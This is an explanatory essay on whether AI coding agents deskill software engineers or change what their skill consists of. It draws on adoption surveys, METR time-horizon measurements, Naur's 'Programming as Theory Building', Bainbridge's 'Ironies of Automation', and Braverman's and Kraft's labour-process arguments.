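# Do AI coding tools deskill software engineers or change what their skill consists of?

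## What software engineers do, and what AI coding tools now do for them

Software engineers build computer programs and keep them useful as users' needs change. AI tools now write much of the code that engineers used to type by hand. People in the field disagree about whether this makes engineers less skilled or moves their skill to other parts of the job. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what those other parts are.

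### One change to a working system

Take an online shop whose checkout already works. The sales department asks the engineers to let customers pay in three monthly instalments.

The request leaves almost everything open. Does the shop wait for the money, or does a lender pay the shop at once and collect from the customer? What happens if the second payment fails, or if the customer returns the goods after paying a third of the price? Consumer credit law may rule out some of the answers. To settle the requirements, engineers need to understand the business, the law and the people who made the request, and to notice questions nobody has thought to raise. They then have a specification, a statement of what the program must do, which they may write in ordinary language, as tests or in formal logic.

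Design means deciding how a change will fit the existing system. Suppose an engineer has to add payment by instalments to a system that assumes every order has exactly one payment. The warehouse ships goods when an order's status reads "paid", and the accounts department counts payments to get its monthly sales. The engineer could record each instalment as a separate order, which is quick, but accounts would then count a purchase paid in three instalments as three sales. Or the engineer could attach a schedule of payments to each order, which means changing code in a dozen places. Choosing well requires knowing how the system works, why earlier engineers built it that way and what the business is likely to want next year. The computer scientist Peter Naur called this kind of knowledge the theory of the program, and held that nobody can write it down in full.

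Then an engineer writes the code, which has to handle details that are easy to miss. Splitting £100 into three charges of £33.33 leaves a penny over. If the program that charges the cards each night crashes halfway through and restarts, it must not charge the first half of the customers twice. The engineer needs to know the programming language and the payment company's interface, and to have some experience of problems like these.

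Tests are small programs that run the new code and compare what it does with the right answer, so whoever writes them has to know that answer. An engineer who forgot about returned goods while writing the code will probably forget them in the tests as well, and every test will pass even though the code is wrong.

A colleague reviews the change before it joins the codebase, which is all of the system's code. The reviewer has to spot mistakes in the lines and also notice what the lines leave out, which is harder. For example, an order is now marked "paid" only after the third month, so the warehouse will hold the goods until then.

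To release the change, the engineers might switch it on for 1% of customers and watch the rate of failed payments. They need to know how the live system behaves and which steps they can undo. They can restore the old code in minutes, but that won't reverse a wrong charge, which requires a refund and an apology.

A month later, a customer who returned the goods complains of a second charge. The program that charges the cards works as its writer intended, but the refund code returns the money without cancelling the remaining scheduled charges. To fix this, an engineer has to reason from a symptom in one part of the system to a cause in another, which goes much faster if somebody remembers the design. If nobody does, the team has what engineers have begun to call cognitive debt, a gap between the system and their understanding of it. The complaint has also exposed a missing requirement, so the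 work goes back to the start.

### Completion, chat and agents

AI tools entered this sequence at the writing of code. Code completion works inside the editor. As the programmer types, a language model proposes the next few words or lines, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In the shop, completion might fill in the function that splits a price into three. A chat assistant answers questions in a separate conversation. The programmer can ask it how the payment company's interface works or paste in an error message, then apply the answer to the code by hand. The programmer therefore decides at each turn what the model sees and what happens to its output.

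A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs programs and tests, and works through a task in many steps with little human input. In *Agentic Programming* (2026), Martin Fowler, a software developer and author, describes how programmers usually use one. The programmer types an instruction, often together with saved guidelines. The agent changes the files directly, runs the code and uses the test results to decide what to do next, and may continue for a long time. People then review the code and the results. An engineer at the shop could give an agent the whole specification for instalments and get back a change to a dozen files, with tests.

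People use agents in two ways. Vibe coding means building software by prompting an AI without reading the code it writes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". In what Fowler calls agentic programming, agents write the code while a person directs them and stays concerned with the code itself, often reviewing it in detail. The same agent can be used for both, so the difference lies in what the person does. In practice it must be a matter of degree, since reviewers can read closely or skim. Fowler thinks people are still responsible for the software's behaviour and inner workings, and that producing it now takes different skills than before.

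### How many engineers use agents, and for how much

JetBrains, which sells coding agents and other programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers around the world between May and July 2026. It found that 90% were using coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Its January survey had found only 74% using specialised AI coding tools of any kind, including agents (JetBrains, 2026).

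A smaller survey gives a much lower figure. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 people in late April, and its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% used agents at work daily and another 13% weekly. The sample included executives, researchers and students, but the mix of jobs does not explain the gap, because the figures for full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application, were almost the same, at 40% and 11%. Definitions may explain some of it, since Stack Overflow offered a separate answer for AI tools that are not autonomous, and 16% chose it. The results also depend on who answers. JetBrains reweights its sample to match the world's developers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*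 (2026) notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's larger annual survey choose to take part and mostly hear of it through the site. It seems safe to say that at least half of professional developers worked with agents every week by the middle of 2026, and quite possibly nine in ten did.

Developers can use an agent every week and still write most of their code by hand, so the share of code that agents write matters more. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers said that, on average, agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code entirely, while they had written about 38% themselves with some AI help and about 27% with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) About 22% of developers relied on agents for more than four fifths of their code. Senior developers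 were more likely than juniors to do so, and people who work mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand. All these figures are based on developers' own estimates.

Developers who delegated writing code to an agent usually still supervised it. In the Stack Overflow survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and 60% blocked them from changing a system without approval.

### How long a task the tools can complete

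The most widely cited measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

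p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

with a and b fitted separately for each model. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and it equals one half where log t = a/b. The length of task at that point is the model's 50% time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the odds on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

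By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best public models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person several days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for a task length of about a work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023.

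The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Most of the human times for the November tasks are estimates. Multiplying a horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

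For software engineers the more important limit is the kind of task. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check the result. The people whose completion times set the scale had no prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. In the online shop example, such a task begins after someone has settled the requirements and ends before anyone has to use or maintain the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. In its November update, METR explored this further by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before.

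Data on work inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts that extrapolate from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, he found the forecasts 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal gives the actual horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. These aren't comparable with the work-week figure, which assumes a 50% success rate, but the gap between the forecasts and the company data is too large to attribute to noise.

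### Three things called deskilling

Writers use "deskilling" for at least three things. In skill loss, an experienced person gets worse at something through lack of practice. In never-skilling, a beginner never learns a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. In job deskilling, an occupation comes to require less skill, regardless of what its current workers can do. Each can happen without the others.

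Srinivasa Desikan's sociological essay *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (2026) describes a possible case of skill loss. During a ChatGPT outage, the developer Namanyay Goel noticed that he had stopped reading documentation and had got used to pasting error messages into the chatbot instead of working out what they meant. He used to do both himself, so this was not never-skilling, and his work still required him to do them when the chatbot was down. One man's account of a lapsed habit is weak evidence that he lost the ability, but it fits the pattern of skill loss.

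Never-skilling can happen only to someone who has not yet learned the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior engineers learn a programming library that none of them knew, half of them with an AI assistant. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that on a quiz straight afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, with the widest gap in debugging (finding and fixing faults). The participants had no knowledge of the library to lose, and nobody's job had changed. Because the quiz came only minutes later, it cannot show that the group with the assistant would never have learned the library, only how never-skilling might begin.

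Job deskilling can leave the worker's own ability untouched. Srinivasa Desikan quotes a junior engineer at a large San Francisco technology company who had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", Anthropic's coding agent, passing on his manager's instructions. He still had the skill he had spent years building, but he grieved that it was now available to anyone.

People who argue about AI and software engineering tend to take one of three positions. Some hold that engineers come to understand a system by writing its code, so those who hand the writing to agents also lose the understanding, the judgement and the reasoning about design. Others think understanding was always the real work, and that engineers have more room for it when they don't have to type the code. Still others expect AI to take over the understanding too, which would leave engineers with little of the old skill to lose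 or redirect.

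## The case that generating code removes understanding

People who worry that coding agents remove understanding often return to *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur wrote the essay against managers and researchers who treated programming as the production of text. He argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. If he was right, programmers who use a tool to produce code faster may not build the knowledge that matters most.

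### Naur's two cases

Naur began with a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written a good one, and group B decided to build on it to make a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B got the full program text with annotations, long written discussions of the design, and a contract for personal advice from group A. It then sent group A its proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group B wanted to add patches instead, which would have destroyed the design's "power and simplicity". Group A's members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

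Group B's compiler came out well because group A was there to catch the mistakes. Other programmers in group B's organisation then took over the compiler without any guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that "amorphous additions of many different kinds" had made it useless.

The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer's sensors and displays. The producer's programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied on their knowledge of the system and the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance on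 its use, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

Two cases are weak evidence. Naur either experienced them himself or heard about them from people who had, and he doesn't report how often good documentation was enough. He also complains in the essay that nobody has properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but his own view hasn't been tested that way either.

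### What a theory is

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, someone who has a theory can do certain things intelligently and can also explain them, answer questions about them and argue about them. Fishing well or telling a good joke takes intelligence, but people can do either without a theory of it. Ryle also denied that intelligence consists in following rules. People can follow rules well or badly, so if intelligence were rule-following, following the rules well would require further rules, and so on without end.

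Naur also argued that a theory cannot be expressed as a set of rules. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other things that behave like them. He thought that nobody can reduce this kind of similarity to criteria, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.

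He named three things that programmers with the theory can do and that documents cannot do for them. The online shop and its instalments illustrate all three.

Engineers who understand a program can explain how it relates to the world. For example, an engineer at a shop can say which part of the code stands for a customer's promise to pay, and why the code ignores what the customer earns. Most of the world is irrelevant to any program, and deciding what to leave out takes knowledge of the world outside the program.

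The engineer can also justify each part of the program. They attached a schedule of payments to each order because the accounts department counts payments to get its monthly sales. A design note could record that reason, but Naur argued that deciding which reasons and design principles apply to a given case always comes down to the programmer's own judgement.

Finally, they can respond well when someone asks for a change. Suppose the shop now wants to sell monthly coffee subscriptions. A subscription is more like a series of separate orders than one order paid in instalments, because the shop sends new coffee every month and the customer can cancel at any time. Someone who noticed only that the payments look like instalments might add subscriptions to the payment schedule. Group B failed at this kind of judgement when it proposed patches for things the compiler could already do.

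Several ways of adding subscriptions would pass every test. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, some of which extend the program's theory naturally while others are patches that don't fit it. Only someone with the theory can tell which is which, and the program's future depends on that judgment. Nedelcu, a developer, explains in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* (2026) that teams are slow to notice bad design because there are no good measurements of maintainability and the effects take months or years to appear.

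### The life and death of programs

In Naur's terms a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results. Its death shows when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team would have to rebuild the theory, which Naur called "strictly impossible" from the documentation alone. Even with some knowledge left over from the original team, he expected the work to be costly and the new theory to disagree with the code in places. He preferred to throw the code away and let the new team solve the problem afresh. (The engineer Sean Goedecke, who uses Naur to defend working with agents, thinks this overstates the difficulty.)

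Naur expected complete revivals to be rare because he found it hardly conceivable that anyone would give a program to people with none of the original team's knowledge. Vibe coding has made a similar situation common. If nobody read the code or thought through the design, no human team has ever had the program's theory, so by Naur's definition the program was never alive.

The claim that documents cannot carry a theory has drawn the most objections. The essay *Holding A Theory* argues that the theory is partly in the code, the documents and the organisation around them. On this reading, group B had all the information it needed but did not know which parts were relevant, and documentation written to guide newcomers could have pointed those parts out. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also treats well-written prose as a highly effective way to pass on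 a theory.

These critics are probably right that "strictly impossible" is too strong, since one failure with one set of documents does not show that every set would fail. But the case against coding agents depends only on the weaker claim that the documents teams write usually fail to pass on the theory, and few teams write anything as thorough as what group B received.

### The step that present-day critics add

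If newcomers can't get the theory from documents, they have to get it some other way. Naur thought they needed to work closely with people who already had it, and compared this to learning to write or to play an instrument. What teaches most, he wrote, is the student's "doing the relevant things under suitable supervision and guidance". Today's argument against coding agents takes this over and adds to it:

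1. The main product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads. (Naur)
2. Nobody can write the theory down in full, so nobody can get it from documents alone. (Naur)
3. People acquire it by doing the relevant work, guided by someone who has it. (Naur)
4. Writing the code is an indispensable part of that work. (new)
5. Directing an agent and checking its output cannot take its place. (new)

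It follows that engineers who delegate the writing never form the theory, and that sooner or later nobody can change their programs sensibly.

The programmer Dave (2025) writes in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, "Theories are developed by doing the work". Dave uses this premise to argue that language models cannot replace programmers, because they take in the output of other people's work and do none themselves. The same premise counts against a person who only receives a model's output. Dave quotes Ryle's comparison of a theory to a path. A farmer can stroll along a path he has made, but to make it he had to dig, cart gravel and drain the ground. Likewise, a person with a theory can move easily between its parts, but had to do a different kind of work to build it. On this reasoning, an engineer who only reads an agent's summary of its changes,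 however clear, has not done the work needed to develop a theory of the program.

Ryle's comparison shows that having a theory differs from building one, but not how many ways there are to build one. Dave's own wording, that nobody can get the theory of a large program without "actually working with" it, is also looser than the slogan, since working with a program could include much besides writing it.

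*Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how, before AI tools, developers learned as a by-product of fixing problems. They searched for answers, read explanations, weighed alternatives and wrote a fix they could understand and justify. An agent does all of those steps at once, so it removes much more than typing. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) applies this to people who have not yet mastered a system. If they hand over the work before they have a theory of the system, they never form one. They will then struggle to review the agent's code, because reviewing means reconstructing someone else's reasoning and they have nothing to compare it with.

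Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that code is a by-product of clarifying a problem, and that nobody can be responsible for something they don't understand. Ewerlöf makes an exception for personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts, whose code people need not read because the consequences of failure are minor. But most software that companies pay engineers to build is in fields such as finance, healthcare and aviation, where the consequences are serious.

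Accounts from working engineers suggest that they can lose the ability to write code and, separately, their understanding of their work. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, describes taking a coding test to see how much skill was left. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught the solution but could not write the code. Anyone who thinks understanding matters most would consider this loss fairly mild, because Malouf still understood the solution. Malouf's account of the working day is more worrying. When colleagues ask technical questions, Malouf pastes them into an agent and rewords its answers, sometimes during the meeting. Answering questions about one's work is part of what Ryle meant by having a theory, and here the agent answers them.

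The other kind of loss can happen to people whose skills are intact. *Agentic Coding Is a Trap* (Faye, 2026) cites Simon Willison, a developer with nearly 30 years' experience, who no longer had a "firm mental model" of what his applications could do and how they worked, which made each new feature harder to think through. Willison lacked the theory, in Naur's sense, of particular programs, but nothing in the quotation suggests that he had forgotten how to program. Critics often treat the two losses as one, but the remedies differ. Exercises can restore a rusty language but won't teach anyone how the shop's refund code works.

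Faye is mainly concerned about people early in their careers. Senior engineers have always gone rusty after moving into management, but by then they had decades of experience writing and debugging code. Companies now ask developers without those decades to supervise agents, which takes the judgement that such experience builds. Faye says reviewing code is at most half of learning to program, but he gives no source for the figure, so it is best read as his opinion.

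### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar trap in chemical plants and cockpits two years before Naur's essay. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with whatever remains, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because the operator has had no practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Operators who spend their time monitoring gradually become more like novices, yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge thought that knowledge also depends on practice. People retrieve quickly only what they use often, and they come to understand a process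 by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice doesn't stick. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now, and those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. An engineer woken at night to repair code that an agent wrote last week lacks both the practice and a current picture of the system.

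A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that for people to check the details, the computer would have to use methods, and work at a speed, that they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Coding agents can produce readable code much faster than anyone can read it.

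Bainbridge also expected the problem to get worse with time. The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes a commenter who calls a similar problem in programming a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, and engineers got their experience by working without AI. Anthropic's own researchers, quoted by Faye, acknowledge a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes the coding skills that overusing it may erode.

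Comparing software engineers with Bainbridge's operators probably understates the risk to engineers in one respect. Her clearest evidence of decay concerned manual control, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research from 1998 showing that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. The comparison overstates the risk in two other respects. First, Bainbridge was mostly concerned with people acting under time pressure, and she concluded that without it they can be impressive problem solvers. Engineers review most code with no emergency under way, and can often restore the previous version when a release fails. Second, her point about attention, that nobody can watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, depends on failures being rare. Reviewers of agents' code still find plenty to correct, but as agents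 improve, reviewers will find less and their job will come to resemble the operator's. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on human training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Her remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, to give them a simulator. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Faye similarly recommends regular spells without AI tools. mpt.solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) at first described his advice as typing code by hand, but its author added a correction after Faye objected. It would make sense to spend those spells on the team's own system, since practice there could maintain both general skill and the theory of the program.

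### Does directing an agent count as doing the work?

Naur's cases do not support the claim that writing code is what builds the theory. The programmers who ruined the compiler wrote their additions themselves, and after ten years of this the organisation still lacked group A's understanding. The cases also don't show that writing code is necessary. The people who knew the industrial system best had spent years installing it and finding its faults, and Naur doesn't say whether they had written any of the main program.

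He thought newcomers should learn the program's place in the real world, how it works, and how the team deals with odd behaviour and requests for changes. An engineer with an agent can learn a lot of this. At the shop, the engineer can find out what the sales department needs, choose between a payment schedule and three separate orders, reject the agent's first design, and work out why a customer who returned the goods was charged again. Another engineer might paste in the department's request and release whatever comes back. People would describe both as directing an agent. An engineer who approves a plan the agent wrote falls between the two, and can feel they have made a decision without weighing any alternatives.

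Writing code forces engineers to make decisions that nobody planned. Someone writing a function that splits £100 three ways has to do something with the spare penny, and someone writing a nightly charging program may wonder what happens if it crashes halfway. When an agent writes the code, it makes these decisions, and even a careful engineer learns that there was a decision to make only by noticing it in the finished code. That engineer could justify the overall design but might be unable to justify each part, as Naur required.

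The careful engineer may also lack a guide. Naur's newcomer learned from people who had the theory of the program, whereas an engineer directing an agent is supposed to be the one who has it. Colleagues on an established team can still guide the engineer. On a new system that agents have written from the start, there may be nobody to ask, unless the agents can hold the theory themselves, which is a separate dispute.

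Group A is the best evidence that people can review others' work well. Its members instantly saw the faults in group B's proposals, but they had built the compiler first and relied on the understanding they already had. The case leaves open whether reviewing could have given them that understanding.

Naur's three abilities would make a good test. Researchers could have comparable teams maintain similar systems for about a year. Some would write the code by hand, some would direct agents closely and make the design decisions, and some would accept most of what the agents produced. Each engineer would then explain, without an agent's help, what a given part of the code represents in the world and why it is built that way, and design a change that nobody had foreseen. Judges who knew the systems well, but not how each engineer had worked, would mark the answers.

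If people who directed the AI closely did as well as those who wrote the code by hand, writing code would not be essential to understanding it, and the critics' case would hold only against careless delegation. If they did clearly worse, the critics would be right about directing AI in general. It seems quite likely that close directors would do well only if they had years of experience writing code by hand. That would support Bainbridge's warning that automation can depend for a while on skills it no longer teaches. It would also make sense to let every team use its usual tools for the unforeseen change, as engineers would at work, and to check the condition of the code some years later.

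The experiments so far have been narrower. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), for instance, found that coding agents raised productivity and harmed users' understanding of the code they had just worked on. Naur's fault-finders built up their knowledge over several years, and his compiler took about ten years to decay, which is longer than coding agents have been in use.

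## The case that deskilling is something employers do

In the argument from Naur, engineers lose understanding as a side effect of how they use a tool. An older argument, from the sociology of work, is that companies arrange work so that the people doing it need to know less, because such people cost less and are easier to control. This argument is about job deskilling, which can happen even when engineers have forgotten nothing.

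### Braverman's thesis

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked in the metal trades before becoming an editor, made this argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He took its economic core from Charles Babbage, who wrote about factories in 1832. Babbage noticed that when one worker does a whole job, the employer pays for the skill that the hardest part requires, even during the easy parts. An employer who splits up the job can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. In Babbage's figures for pin-making, employing only craftsmen who could do every step would have more than doubled the cost of labour, even if they worked just as fast.

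Suppose a change to an online shop takes ten hours, of which two need an engineer who costs £80 an hour and eight need only somebody who costs £30 an hour. Having the engineer do everything costs £800. Splitting the work costs 2 × £80 + 8 × £30 = £400, even though nobody works faster. The saving is real only if the work can be split this way without spoiling the result.

Braverman's other main source was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". As a gang boss at a steelworks, Taylor found that machinists deliberately worked slowly, because employers cut the price per piece whenever output rose. He admitted to them that in their place he would do the same. He concluded that managers could not set the pace of work they didn't understand, so they had to collect the workers' knowledge, turn it into rules and do all the planning themselves. Each worker would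 then get instructions, usually in writing and at least a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. To apply this to metal-cutting, Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years and put the results into a slide rule. His machinists had to follow its settings instead of their own judgement. Taylor expected the full benefits only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

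Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He avoided the more common phrase "mental and manual labour" because he thought managers would divide mental work in the same way, with a few people planning and the rest carrying out the plan. He therefore expected a small group to keep the special knowledge and a large group to do simple work for much lower pay, rather than everyone losing skill.

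The thesis makes one claim about what employers want and another about what happens to work as a whole. The two need different evidence, and the claim about employers has held up much better.

### Programmers in the 1970s

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied the deskilling thesis to programming in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), after interviewing programmers and their managers. He called structured programming the "centerpiece" of managers' efforts to deskill programmers. Structured programming limits programmers to a few standard ways of ordering a program's steps, such as repeating a block or choosing between two, instead of letting the program jump to any point in the code. Kraft thought that having fewer permitted structures made programmers easier to supervise. He objected to ready-made modules for a similar reason, since a programmer who assembles existing parts has less to write.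 In a chief programmer team, one senior programmer leads a group of assistants, which resembles Braverman's division between those who conceive and those who execute.

Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, reached a similar view of structured programming in *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979). Both authors found that programmers grumbled about these changes but didn't resist them.

Employers in the 1960s had good reason to want cheaper programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray, in *Software as Labor Process*, cite a 1967 estimate that the United States had 100,000 programmers and immediately needed at least 50,000 more. *Fortune* described programming as probably the country's best-paid technological occupation, and service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison. Ensmenger and Aspray argue that high-level languages, structured programming and software engineering methods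 all reflected companies' worries about finding, training and managing programmers. The ambition to industrialise programming was also explicit. Haldar, in *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, quotes Doug McIlroy's call at the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering for "mass-production techniques" and catalogues of standard parts.

Ensmenger and Aspray warn, however, that most surviving sources were written for managers and describe an ideal. These sources are good evidence that managers wanted more control, but not that they got it.

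Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who did much to establish structured programming, thought Kraft had the facts backwards. In *A book review*, Dijkstra (1978) complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence. Kraft had written, for example, that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with younger, cheaper ones. Dijkstra could not believe this of any manager he had met, because competent programmers were so scarce that replacing them would have been foolish.

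He also explained the change differently. Better tools had mechanised much of the clerical tedium in programming, while "the non-routine aspects of the programming task remained". People also wanted computers to do more ambitious things, so the profession as a whole needed more intellectual sophistication than before. Dijkstra thought older programmers with little formal training might well lose their jobs because the work had become too hard for them. He also suggested that dividing the labour could be a way of giving less gifted people something useful to do.

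Dijkstra had no data either, and the managers he happened to meet were not a representative sample. His account and Kraft's can also look the same to an older programmer out of work, who would see younger people using new methods in either case. The accounts differ on whether the younger people needed to know more or less, and neither author measured that.

Later developments favour Dijkstra's view. Robert Glass's *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a 2005 column in *Communications of the ACM*, reviews the forecasts of deskilling. Kraft had thought that locked computer rooms, where only operators could touch the machines, separated "head" work from "hand" work, but computers soon stood on every desk. Programming was expected to become more fragmented, but software became more complex instead. Glass also notes that structured programming gave way to object-oriented programming, which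 nobody accused of deskilling. This point is weaker because the newer languages kept the structured constructs. Programmers accepted the restrictions of structured programming and still needed as much skill as before.

The most telling failure concerns maintenance, which Kraft and Greenbaum treated as especially easy for bureaucratic managers to control. Decades later, Glass still called it "untamed". On Naur's account, this is because even a small change can require the theory of the whole program. In the online shop example, the eight cheap hours of work could therefore never be separated from the two expensive ones.

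Glass still conceded part of the case. He thought managers had supported methodologies to impose control, and he could imagine them trying to deskill programmers in future.

### Skill across the whole economy

The evidence also weighs against Braverman's broader claim that capitalism tends to reduce the skill in most work. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, compares the jobs Americans held in 1900 and 2000. The share who were machine operatives or non-farm labourers fell from 26% to 12%, while professional and technical workers rose from 4% to 16%. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% to more than 80%. Education continued to raise wages throughout the century, which is hard to explain unless employers had a use for it.

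Braverman had anticipated such figures and distrusted them. He argued that census categories ignore how much farmers and farm labourers know, and that they count factory workers as semi-skilled merely because they use machines. He also thought craft jobs could lose their content while keeping their names. Adler grants some truth to each objection but thinks it takes "a huge effort of imagination" to reconcile the figures with general deskilling. Almost all researchers who used separate measures of skill found a modest rise, and none found that work had become meaningfully more polarised.

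Other critics, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, a charge he had tried to answer in his introduction. Adler, himself sympathetic to Marx, makes a subtler version of this criticism. He divides skill into mastering complex tasks and mastering the relations that coordinate one person's work with other people's. Judging jobs by how much autonomy they allow captures what craftsmen lost but misses the second kind of skill, which often grew.

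Averages across an economy reveal little about any one occupation, though. If farm labourers' children become laboratory technicians, average skill rises even if laboratory work is getting simpler. Adler accepts that the general rise includes many cases of deskilling. Many of Braverman's successors have therefore stopped predicting universal deskilling. They hold instead that competition forces employers to keep changing how people work, and that employers and workers then contest the results. On this view, the outcome for software engineers depends on bargaining power and on which engineers have it.

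### Who sets the pace

Amazon gave an early example. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reporter Noam Scheiber wrote about engineers there who compared their work to that of the company's warehouses. *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (Picciano, 2025) reproduces much of the report. In the warehouses, robots now bring the shelves to workers who used to walk miles to find items. Amazon has kept hiring warehouse workers, but each one now picks hundreds of items an hour instead of dozens, and some complain that the job has become extremely repetitive.

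Three engineers told Scheiber that managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. Using the tools was optional in theory, but output affected performance reviews. One engineer's team had shrunk to about half its size in a year and still had to produce roughly the same amount of code. The shorter time allowed for building features bears more directly on skill. An engineer said that a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be built in a few days, which was possible only with AI and fewer meetings to get feedback and explore alternatives.

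The labour economist Lawrence Katz explained that the old pace allowed more thought because a complicated project might take a month or two and "no one could monitor it". Taylor's machinists protected their slack by hiding how fast they could work. Software engineers had similar protection without trying, because nobody could say how long a feature ought to take. If agents make finishing times shorter and more predictable, managers can set how long each task should take.

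Amazon disputed the implications, saying that it regularly reviews whether teams have enough people and uses AI to augment engineers' expertise. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written that AI saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years on upgrading old software, work that few engineers would miss. The report relies on a handful of engineers, one of whom described only modest gains from AI, so it can't show how common the speed-up was even within Amazon. The tools have also improved greatly since then.

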